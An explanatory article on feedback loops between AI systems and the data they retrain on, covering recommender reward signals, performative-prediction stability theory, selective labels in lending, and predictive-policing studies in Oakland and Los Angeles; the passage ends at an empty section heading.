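# Feedback loops between AI systems and their data sources, and human oversight

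## What is a feedback loop between an AI system and its data?

A feedback loop between an AI system and its data is a cycle in which the system's output changes the data that it or its successor later learns from. Most AI systems in use today are built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts a model until its outputs fit examples that engineers have collected. The data source may be people's behaviour, official records, the web or other models. When a model ranks videos, sets loan terms or directs police patrols, people act on its output, and their actions are recorded in the next batch of data. A weather model has no such loop, because its forecasts don't affect the weather it will learn from next.

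Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human-AI Coevolution* that librarians, friends and television advertising have always steered people's choices. In their view, AI recommenders differ mainly in degree. These systems are on every large platform and record each suggestion and response, and companies can retrain them with little or no human oversight.

### Once round the cycle

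For example, each time a short-video app shows someone a video, the company logs which video it was, who saw it, how long they watched, and whether they swiped away or pressed "like" or "dislike".

The company wants to know whether the viewer was glad to have seen the video, but the logs do not record that. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a paper by Google engineers about YouTube Shorts, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) note that a long watch may mean enjoyment or just passive viewing, and a short one may mean dislike or quick satisfaction. So the company uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it actually wants. Total watch time favours long videos, while the share of a video that people finish favours short ones. Chang and colleagues built a model that first estimates how much of the watching can be explained by the video's length, the session and the viewer's habits,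 then treats the remainder as evidence of preference. In live tests, the model raised a primary measure of viewer enjoyment, itself a proxy but presumably a closer one, by 2.67%.

Next, engineers train the model. They turn the proxy into a score, called the reward signal, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to raise it. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company with 400 million daily users, gives an unusually exact account of one reward signal. The system compares the time a person spent on a video with the time the same person spent on earlier videos of similar length. Plays that rank in the top quarter of a batch by this comparison score +1, unless the viewer objected to the video. An explicit "dislike" scores −1, and everything else scores zero. Training then makes recommendations like those that scored +1 more probable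 and recommendations like those that scored −1 less probable. If a viewer watches a video with mild interest and doesn't press anything, that play will usually have no effect on this part of the training.

The loop begins to close once the company deploys the model and people react to what it shows them. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses watch time as his leading example. A platform displays videos with high predicted watch time more prominently, which increases the time people spend on them. The prediction thus changes the outcome it was supposed to forecast, and the app logs that outcome with its other data.

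The loop closes when the company retrains the model on newly collected data and deploys the new version. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking model for YouTube Music's homepage trains continuously on the past four weeks of logs, and that Google ships a new version at regular intervals. Nearly everything the model learns about listeners' behaviour on that page therefore comes from pages that recent versions of the model helped to arrange.

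A feedback loop can be helpful. Once Kuaishou's new recommendation system served a quarter of all traffic, the company compared two versions of it, trained on roughly the same number of examples. The first learned only from recommendations made by the older system, while the second also learned from people's reactions to the new system's own recommendations. In the main app, video views fell by 0.9% with the first version, compared with the previous model, and rose by 0.7% with the second. Likes and comments also fell with the first and rose with the second. Watch time rose with both, by 1.1% with the first and 0.6% with the second. The loop mostly helped by the company's own measures, but those measures don't show whether viewers were better off.

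### Reinforcing and self-correcting loops

Loops differ in how they affect a small initial change. A reinforcing loop amplifies it. For example, a video that ranks slightly higher gets more views, those views become evidence that people want it, and the next version of the model ranks it higher again. Ranganathan and colleagues describe this pattern on YouTube Music, where songs that people have already played crowd out new releases. The new songs may be just as good, but they lack the play history that the model requires to score them with confidence.

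In a self-correcting loop, an initial change shrinks as its effects feed back into the system. Hardt's example is a traffic forecast. Drivers follow the recommended route, jam it, and so make the forecast wrong. If the jam then enters the data, the service sends the next drivers elsewhere. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) measured how recommendations concentrate traffic. They simulated Florence, Milan and Rome using routes recommended by commercial services such as Google Maps and TomTom, and raised the share of drivers who followed them from zero to everyone. At full adoption in heavy traffic, the number of different road segments in use fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome. Carbon dioxide emissions fell when few drivers followed the recommendations, but as more did, four of the six services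 in Rome raised emissions above the level without navigation, by as much as 9%. The researchers deliberately requested routes based on typical traffic, so the simulated jams never reached the services, and the results don't show how well live data would reduce these effects.

Medicine has both kinds of feedback loop. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, contrast two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff follow up with the high-risk patients, and some of them stay well as a result. The other predicts death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies, the record appears to confirm the prediction. The first loop is clearly better, but it can also mislead a retrained model. Patients who stayed well because of the follow-up are recorded as not having returned,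 so a model retrained on those records without accounting for the follow-up may rate similar patients as low-risk.

Engineers often call reinforcing loops "positive" feedback and self-correcting loops "negative" feedback. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, warn that other writers use the same words for good and bad results, so they can end up calling a harmful reinforcing loop "negative". They also warn that the label doesn't show whether a loop is stable. A reinforcing loop may level out, as when a video has reached everyone who might watch it, while a self-correcting loop may swing back and forth, as when drivers all leave a jammed road at once and jam the alternative. Whether a model stabilizes under repeated retraining depends on how much its own predictions change the outcome.

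One system can contain both kinds. The YouTube Music team tried to help new releases by multiplying their scores by a bonus just before display, without changing the model. Impressions of new songs jumped for the first few days, then dropped sharply, and were back to normal within the two-week test. Engagement with new releases did not change significantly. Ranganathan and colleagues give two reasons: the model learned through retraining that these songs got more exposure than their clicks justified, and a separate rule on the page demotes items that people see and ignore. The experiment does not separate the two effects, but Ranganathan and colleagues say the rule acts faster. Either way, other parts of the system adapted to the team's manual correction and cancelled its effect within days.

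### What the system changes

Feedback loops differ in whether they reinforce or correct and in which part of the system they affect. Pagan and colleagues sorted the loops in 24 research papers into five types by the part affected. A bank's lending model can produce all five.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | People from a group that the bank often refuses stop applying |
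| Individual | The person | A loan or a refusal alters someone's real ability to repay |
| Feature | The recorded facts that the model uses as inputs | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | The bank sees repayment only from people who got a loan |

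Some of these loops have a strategic variant, which Pagan and colleagues call adversarial, where people change their behaviour to get a better decision. An applicant might open several credit lines to improve their credit score without becoming more able to repay. Model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on other models' output, is closest to the last row of the table, although the classification was designed for decisions about individuals.

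To show that the types behave differently, the same researchers simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single video. The platform recommended the video to anyone whose predicted interest was above one half, and retrained its model after every round. In the sampling version, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed, so the less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. In the outcome version, a recommendation made users more likely to click whatever their interest, and the model ended up overestimating one group's interest and underestimating the other's, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the feature version, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, but the loop removed the error because each round brought in more accurate information.

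The researchers wrote these mechanisms into the simulation, so the sizes of the effects mean little for any real platform. But the remedy would still depend on the type of feedback loop. A platform that learns only from the videos it chose to show can show some at random and see how viewers respond. This would not restore tastes that earlier recommendations had already changed. A log of viewing times also looks much the same whether the system has discovered what someone likes or changed it.

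### Who runs the loop, and how fast

A company or public body makes decisions at each step, starting with the choice of proxy. Kuaishou chose playing time because every video produces some, and because it reflects the time people spend in the app, which the company counts among its most important measures. The institution also pays for the data. Surveys measure what viewers value more directly, but they cost more than viewing logs, which come free with every video, and few viewers answer them. Public bodies are similarly tempted to use records they already keep, such as arrests as a proxy for crime. Arrests are a poor proxy if the police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same offence.

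The institution also decides when to retrain and when to stop. Commercial pressure has long favoured frequent retraining. *Monolith* (2022), which describes a recommendation system already in production, concludes that the live model should be updated as often as possible for the best performance. Outsiders usually cannot check what a platform does. Pedreschi and colleagues note that researchers have no information about how often platforms retrain.

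Human oversight means people monitoring a system, with the ability and authority to intervene, override or stop it. Both parts of the definition count. Someone who watches a dashboard and cannot halt a release is not overseeing anything, and neither is a manager with a stop button and no way of knowing when to press it. Two lengths of time help to judge whether oversight can work:

- Loop time runs from a model's action to the deployment of a version trained on the consequences.
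- Correction time runs from the appearance of a fault to a change by people that removes it.

If an app retrains its model daily and engineers need three weeks to notice, diagnose and repair a fault, about twenty versions will have trained on data that the fault affected. If the app trains on four weeks of logs, as YouTube Music does, some of that data will stay in use for up to four weeks after the repair, unless somebody removes it. A short loop time also helps, because a good repair reaches users sooner.

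The gap between these two times is already visible on YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a ranking model for the video watch page takes hours, while real evidence of viewers' satisfaction takes days or weeks to arrive. The team has handed much of the engineering to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks. The agents write changes to the model, test them on live traffic and gather the results. They run around a hundred experiments a week, compared with between one and ten when engineers did the work. One agent rewrote the reward signal, and its version performed better than the engineers' in live tests. People supply the initial idea and review the metrics at the end. Their review is real oversight if they can refuse a launch, but the metrics they rely on are proxies for viewers'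 satisfaction.

*CORAL* (2026) describes an agent that manages the settings of a large video service without even that step in its routine. Every few days the agent studies the results of its last configuration, proposes a new one and applies it directly to the live recommender. An optimiser keeps each proposal within a fixed computing budget, which protects the company's servers but does not measure whether viewers are getting what they want.

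Three questions follow. The first is how the parts of the loop reinforce one another: a data source that the model has shaped, a reward signal that only approximates what people want, users who adapt, and institutions that profit from the result. The second is whether people can keep correction time short enough as loop time falls. The third is which assumptions behind the answers still need testing. Testing them is hard partly because platforms own most of the relevant data and rarely publish it. Pedreschi and colleagues call for records that follow the same loop over time, with what the system recommended, how people reacted and when the company retrained it.

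## When does repeated retraining settle down, and when does it run away?

If a company keeps retraining a model on data that the model has shaped, the successive versions may settle, swing back and forth, or move further away each time. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave general conditions under which the versions settle. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome.

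### Stable models and optimal models

Textbook machine learning assumes that the data comes from one fixed distribution, whatever model the engineers choose. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model, using a distribution map written D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that would follow if someone deployed the model with those parameters. Companies rarely know this map. They see the data that followed from the models they deployed, and can only guess what data another model would have led to.

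A model can then be "best" in two senses. A stable model has the lowest average error on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest average error when every candidate faces the data that its own deployment would produce. In symbols, with ℓ(z; θ) for the error of model θ on example z:

- Stable: θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z from D(θ_S). The data stays put while θ varies.
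- Optimal: θ_O minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z from D(θ). The data moves with θ.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. The coin lands heads 60% of the time by default, and a forecast of 50% plus θ adds 0.2 × θ to the chance of heads. The stable model forecasts 62.5%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal model forecasts 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because the more extreme forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. A model can therefore be optimal partly because it influences the outcome, and the definition doesn't require that influence to benefit anyone.

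### When the data reacts weakly enough

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is an upper bound on how far the data distribution shifts when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how steeply the error rises as the parameters leave their best values. High curvature helps retraining settle down because a small shift in the data then changes the best parameters only a little. The smoothness β measures how strongly a change in the data changes the slope of the error.

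Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives this contraction bound as the basic convergence result. Weak feedback also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one, since the bound on their distance is proportional to ε/γ.

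Outside these limits retraining may still converge, but it can also never settle. In the simplest counterexample, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. If a model predicts 0, the outcomes are all 1, so the next model predicts 1. The outcomes are then all 0, and retraining alternates between the two predictions forever, since no stable model exists.

That example is more realistic than it looks, because doctors and schools often act at a threshold, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*. If a hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 20%, a patient who moves from 19.9% to 20.1% is now treated, and the outcome jumps. They call the usual assumptions that limit a model's influence "patently false in practice". When feedback is smooth but strong, a stable model exists,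 but they cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one can be PPAD-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the institution choose at random among several models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a large family of learning algorithms produces a stable mixture of models however people respond to predictions. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had lower error on the data the mixture generated. In the counterexample above, the institution could predict 0.5 half the time and slightly less than 0.5 the rest of the time. Outcomes would then split evenly between 0 and 1, and no single prediction could do noticeably better than the mixture, although the mixture would be useless as a forecast.

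Their newer method needs far fewer deployments to find such a mixture, but the number still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A platform that can deploy a few dozen times a year, their own example, could do this for a small model but certainly not for one with billions of parameters. The guarantee also requires a convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped one, but a deep neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters.

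### Strong feedback and the stable signal

Hardt approaches strong feedback differently. He assumes that some part of the outcome does not depend on the model, and asks whether retraining will find it. For a video, suppose that

average watch time = a × stable signal + b × current prediction.

The stable signal might be the video's quality, with weight a. The feedback strength b is positive here because a high prediction makes a video more prominent.

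Engineers now retrain the model to minimise the squared error plus a penalty, d times the square of the prediction. Penalties of this kind, known as regularisation, usually serve to stop a model from fitting noise. If m is the average watch time in the new data, training looks for the prediction f that minimises (f − m)² + d × f². Setting the derivative to zero gives f = m/(1 + d), and therefore

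next prediction = (a × stable signal + b × current prediction) / (1 + d).

The table follows this rule with a = 1, a signal of 1 and a first prediction of 0.

| Retraining | b = 0.5, d = 0 | b = 1.2, d = 0 | b = 1.2, d = 0.5 | b = −1.2, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.63 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| In the long run | settles at 2 | grows without limit | settles at 3.33 | swings ever wider |

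The resting point is the value that the rule leaves unchanged, a × signal / (1 + d − b). Each retraining multiplies the distance from it by b/(1 + d), so the predictions settle only if b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. This agrees with the condition of Perdomo and colleagues. For squared error without a penalty, γ and β are equal and the absolute value of b must stay below 1. A penalty adds curvature, which raises this limit. In the last column of the table, the feedback is self-correcting, as with traffic forecasts, but each correction overshoots by more than the one before.

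With b = 0.5, the model settles on a prediction of 2, and people do watch for 2 units. The prediction is accurate, but only 1 of those units comes from the video itself, and the model causes the other. With b = 1.2 and the penalty, the model settles on 3.33 while people watch for 5. The penalty stops the runaway but makes the model permanently underestimate how long people watch.

Hardt therefore makes no claim for the absolute numbers, but his result preserves the ranking. If one video's signal is twice another's, its settled prediction is also twice as high. He gives the example of a click that depends 90% on the model's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, and concludes that retraining will eventually settle on quality.

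Retraining can take a long time to correct a bad ranking. Suppose, with b = 1.2 and d = 0.5, that a weak video with a signal of 1 starts with a prediction of 10, and a better one with a signal of 2 starts at 0. The better video overtakes the weak one at the seventh retraining, which takes a week if the company retrains daily and seven months if it retrains monthly. Until then, viewers see the weak video ranked above the better one.

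Instead of using the penalty, engineers can rescale all the scores to the same overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the right ranking for any positive b, however large, unless the first model had everything exactly backwards. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most b/(a + b). In the 90-to-10 example that factor is 0.9, so reducing the error tenfold could take 22 retrainings.

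The ranking result also depends on b being the same for every item. Hardt allows b to vary and finds that each item then has its own resting point, signal/(1 + d − b). For example, without a penalty, a video with a signal of 1 and b = 0.2 settles at 1.25, while one with a signal of 0.8 and b = 0.5 settles at 1.6. The worse video permanently ranks higher because promotion helps it more. Promotion probably does help some videos more than others, so this seriously limits the optimistic reading.

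### Measuring the feedback strength

Since so much depends on b, it would help to know its value. In Hardt's model, three successive versions are enough. The signal is the same in every round, so it cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the next:

b = (1 + d) × (third − second) / (second − first).

The first column of the table gives (1.75 − 1.5)/(1.5 − 1) = 0.5, and the runaway column gives (3.64 − 2.2)/(2.2 − 1) = 1.2. The method therefore works on loops that haven't settled yet and on loops that never will, so a company could use it as an early test for runaway feedback.

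Once b is known, the stable signal can be calculated, and Hardt notes that engineers could skip the remaining rounds by moving directly to the stable point of the original, unpenalized problem. This is risky when b exceeds 1. With b = 1.2, that point is −5 times the signal, so it ranks the best video last even though it is self-consistent.

The estimate is also fragile. Suppose b is really 0.5, but a school holiday lifts the signal from 1 to 1.3 just before the third version. The predictions are then 1, 1.5 and 2.05, and the formula returns 1.1. Engineers would conclude that a harmless loop was running away. Hardt acknowledges that three versions are no longer enough to identify b if the signal or the feedback changes over time.

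Real data is also noisy. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that deploys slightly altered versions of a model alongside the current one and compares the resulting data. Because the versions run at the same time, a school holiday should affect them all. The method estimates how far the next model moves for each unit of change in the deployed one, a quantity comparable to b/(1 + d).

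Near the stable point, this quantity was about 0.13 in a simulation where predictions decide which students get extra support, and 0.07 for a program that learns whether a language model should answer in a fast or a slow mode. Both are far below 1. But the students' results were simulated, and the language-model experiment was stylised and used test questions. Neither number comes from a commercial platform, and Gao and colleagues say the strength of feedback is generally unknown in applications.

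Their experiments also show how errors accumulate. An unlucky sample in one round produces a slightly wrong model, which then distorts the data for the next round. In an artificial lending market with a feedback strength of 0.57, the researchers computed 95% confidence intervals after twenty rounds that ignored the error inherited from earlier rounds. These intervals contained their target only 89% of the time. An interval from a single round of training contained the stable model just 4% of the time, because the model was still far from it after one round.

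### A settled model can still do harm

Stability means that predictions match the data, but they can match because the model made things worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because the treatment has side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted outlook. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from exactly the patients who benefit from it.

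To use invented numbers, suppose 60% of patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without treatment, while 40% of patients with fast tumours survive with treatment and 20% without. The centre used to treat everyone, so the first model correctly predicts 60% survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. The centre then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, and survival in the fast group falls to 20%.

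The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died. With groups of equal size, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so anyone monitoring it would see an improvement. In their own numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful deployments that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

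The study covers a single deployment, but retraining would not help. The second model would learn the new survival figures, 60% and 20%, and the centre would treat the same patients as before. The loop has settled after one round on a stable and accurate model, even though twice as many patients with fast tumours survived under the old policy. Treating only patients with predicted survival below 50% would also lead to a stable model, but it would preserve survival in both groups and spare the slow group the side effects. The centre cannot tell from the data which of these two loops it is in unless someone compares survival with and without treatment.

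A falling AUC can be equally misleading. If doctors use a prediction to help the patients at highest risk, those patients come to resemble everyone else, and the model gets worse at telling them apart. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it even though it was helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI still centres on predictive performance.

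A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of an outcome, 40% do have that outcome. They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changed treatments had no effect on the outcome. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for decisions seems too strong, because sparing people a treatment that does nothing for them is useful, as the slow-tumour group shows. But the result does mean that a model which improves the outcome it predicts must lose its calibration, at least until someone retrains it.

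The paper's proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The paper recommends giving the model to some randomly chosen clinicians, withholding it from others, and comparing how their patients fare. This recommendation does not depend on the restrictions in the proofs.

### What the theorems assume

Hardt's result holds only if the outcome contains a stable signal. If a is zero, the outcome reflects only the model's own influence, and rescaled retraining preserves the first model's ranking. The same algebra applies to language models that learn partly from model-written text, with fresh human writing as the signal. A stable signal is independent of the model, but whether it reflects what viewers value depends entirely on the choice of proxy. Raw watch time, for example, favours long videos, so retraining on it would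 settle partly on length.

The feedback must also keep a fixed form. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, which rules out people who learn from experience how to deal with it. In Hardt's basic rule, the outcome rises linearly with the prediction. He extends the rule to several curved responses, provided that the engineers train with a matching measure of error. A linear response can't continue forever, since nobody can watch for more than 24 hours a day. A real runaway loop would reach some such limit and stay there.

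The environment may change for reasons unrelated to the model. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital whose patients grow older on average. Hardt shows that retraining can remain stable under steady drift. As long as the size of b stays below 1 + d by some fixed margin in every round, the first model's influence fades, and a seasonal signal leads to predictions that repeat with the seasons. But if the signal or the feedback changes arbitrarily, there may be no stable point, and retraining can only follow the changes with a delay.

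All of Hardt's main results assume that each round brings enough data about every kind of item. The results still hold if a platform shows some videos a thousand times more often than others. But if it stops showing a video altogether, it gets no new watch times to correct a low prediction, and the video's quality can no longer influence what the model learns.

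## What happens when a system's decisions determine which data is collected?

When a bank rejects a loan applicant, it gets no evidence that could prove the decision wrong, just as a platform gets none about a video it never shows. The applicant might have repaid, but the bank's next model trains only on people earlier versions accepted. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome a model learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, the court can't observe what that person would have done if released. A benefits office likewise finds errors only in the files it reviews, as when the Dutch tax authority singled out families for checks on childcare benefits.

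*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes unobserved outcomes that exist from those that never occur. For example, an unreported burglary still happened, but a rejected loan applicant has no repayment record.

Retraining on accepted cases can go badly wrong even if the model doesn't influence anyone's behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example that can be translated into lending. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a short credit history and one in ten has a long one. The model has a single parameter, which raises the score of people with long histories by as much as it lowers everyone else's, and the bank lends to anyone whose score is at least zero. If the bank knew all the outcomes, training would set the parameter to zero and everyone would get a loan. But if the first model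 slightly favours long histories, the bank lends only to that tenth of applicants and sees all of them repay, so retraining pushes the parameter to the highest value allowed. The other nine-tenths then get the lowest score the model can give, and the bank keeps rejecting them even though they would all repay.

This model is deliberately crude. A better model could score the two groups separately, but it would still have no evidence about the people it rejects. Testing it on accepted applicants wouldn't reveal the mistake, since they all repay as predicted. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* cites research on real credit models, which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

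Predictive policing, in which police forces use past crime data to decide where to patrol or whom to watch, has a similar problem. The officers who act on a prediction also write many of the records used to train the next model.

### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested what this could mean in Oakland, California. They needed a measure of crime that didn't come from the police, so they chose illegal drug use, which a national health survey measures. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid. The estimated rate of drug use varied little across the city, but the largely non-white and poor neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

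Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on the police records for every day of 2011. In this algorithm, each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in its square for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Police give extra attention to the squares with the highest predictions. Black residents would have experienced this targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across these groups.

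That disparity doesn't require a feedback loop, because the algorithm reproduced an imbalance in the old records. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would happen in the targeted squares. The direction of this result follows from the assumption, and the 20% is a guess, so the simulation is weak evidence of how strong real loops are.

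Some readers objected that PredPol trains on crime reports rather than arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the Oakland data was a version of the police department's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified language. The distinction probably matters little for drug offences, since few drug deals have a victim who calls the police. A more serious limitation is that the Oakland study used no predictions from an actual deployment, as The Markup (2021) points out in its own analysis of PredPol. Vendors had not released the data needed to study such predictions.

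### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve exactly. A police officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, marked with its district. Every day goes as follows:

1. The department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the district marked on it.
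2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the department adds a ball for that district.

Suppose the two districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball for each. Days without a discovery change nothing, so the table lists only the discoveries in one possible run.

| Discovery | District | Balls for A and B | Chance that the officer goes to A next |
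|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 2 and 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | 3 and 1 | 75% |
| 3 | B | 3 and 2 | 60% |
| 4 | A | 4 and 2 | 67% |

Another run could just as easily have favoured B. After four discoveries the urn holds six balls, and A is equally likely to have one, two, three, four or five of them. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. So even though the two districts are identical, there is a 50% chance that one of them ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

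In general, the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B because officers used to patrol A more, A's final share will probably lie between 50% and 70%, with an average of exactly 60%. So when crime is equal, the loop on average preserves the old imbalance without making it worse, but the data will never correct it.

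The urn model does worse when crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the department will eventually send every patrol to B, whereas dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52%. This can take a very long time, however. Ignoring random variation, the number of B balls grows as the number of A balls raised to the power 1.1. Starting from one ball each, B therefore reaches 90% of patrols only when A has about 3.5 billion balls.

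Patrols concentrate in one area much faster when crime rates differ more between areas and when the system discards old data sooner. One simulation used estimated drug incidents for the two Oakland areas with the most police records, 3.69 and 2.82 a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate PredPol's practice of training only on recent data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the area with more incidents approached 100%, although it had only 56.7% of the estimated incidents.

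### Reported crime, and a correction

The urn so far contains only discovered crimes, which officers find because a prediction sent them to a district. Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby. If their reports match the true crime rates, they provide a stable signal. Suppose discovered and reported crimes count equally, with rates of 10% and 11% as before. If s is B's share of patrols, it settles where

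s = 0.11 × (1 + s) / [0.11 × (1 + s) + 0.10 × (2 − s)].

The solution is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland areas, the same calculation gives about 60% instead of 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports weaken the runaway feedback without removing the error, though very little error remains in the urn model. In their simulations, PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes. Reports can also be a poor guide to crime. Lum and Isaac note that people's willingness to call the police depends partly on how much they trust them, and a model would learn those differences.

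To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes more often in the district that gets more patrols. When an officer discovers a crime in one district, the department keeps the record with a probability equal to the other district's current share of patrols. For example, suppose officers spend 75 days in A and 25 in B, and discover a crime on one day in five in each. They discover 15 crimes in A and 5 in B. The department keeps, on average, a quarter of A's records and three-quarters of B's, which is 3.75 from each, so recorded crime is again equal. The department counts any reported crimes in full and applies the correction only to discovered ones.

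Over 300 simulated years with the Oakland data, PredPol's uncorrected predictions varied wildly from run to run. With the correction, they were still very noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio. The correction doesn't require access to the software's internals, so a police force could apply it to a commercial product.

But the correction discards more than half of the department's records in the example above, and it works only under two conditions. First, every district must have some chance of a visit, because no correction can supply records from a place that nobody visits. The simulated officers chose their district at random, whereas PredPol sends real officers to the highest-ranked places. Second, officers must find crimes at the true rate wherever they go. If they are quicker to make arrests in one district, the corrected model will learn that pattern too.

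### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed an experiment with real patrols. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop PredPol's algorithm. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps marking twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Each day, the map came at random from either the algorithm or a crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The comparison covers 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

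The researchers found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of map had no effect, so neither result suggests an effect. Total arrests in the divisions stayed about the same or fell slightly. But officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts'. The researchers attribute this to the higher crime in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per crime were no higher there. In the Foothill division, arrests per crime were lower in the algorithm's boxes (8.5%) than in the analysts' (14.9%).

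The trial provides good evidence against a large immediate effect on whom the police arrest, compared with what analysts were already doing. It can't show whether the analysts' maps, or arrests in general, were fair to begin with, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They add that it did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop. Each division alternated between the two kinds of map, so crimes recorded on an algorithm day could enter the history that both the algorithm and the analyst used later. If the records became gradually more distorted, the distortion would have affected both sets of maps, and comparing them would not have revealed it. The trial lasted only 167 to 239 days in each division. To find a slow loop, researchers would need to assign whole areas to one method for years and compare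 them using a measure of crime that doesn't depend on the police.

There is also less reason to expect a strong loop in Los Angeles. The algorithm there used burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. It did not learn from arrests, so the doubling of arrests inside its boxes never entered its training data. Oakland's drug records, by contrast, depended heavily on where the police looked. The trial and the simulations are therefore compatible, and Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for models that use arrests or crimes where the police have more discretion.

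### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

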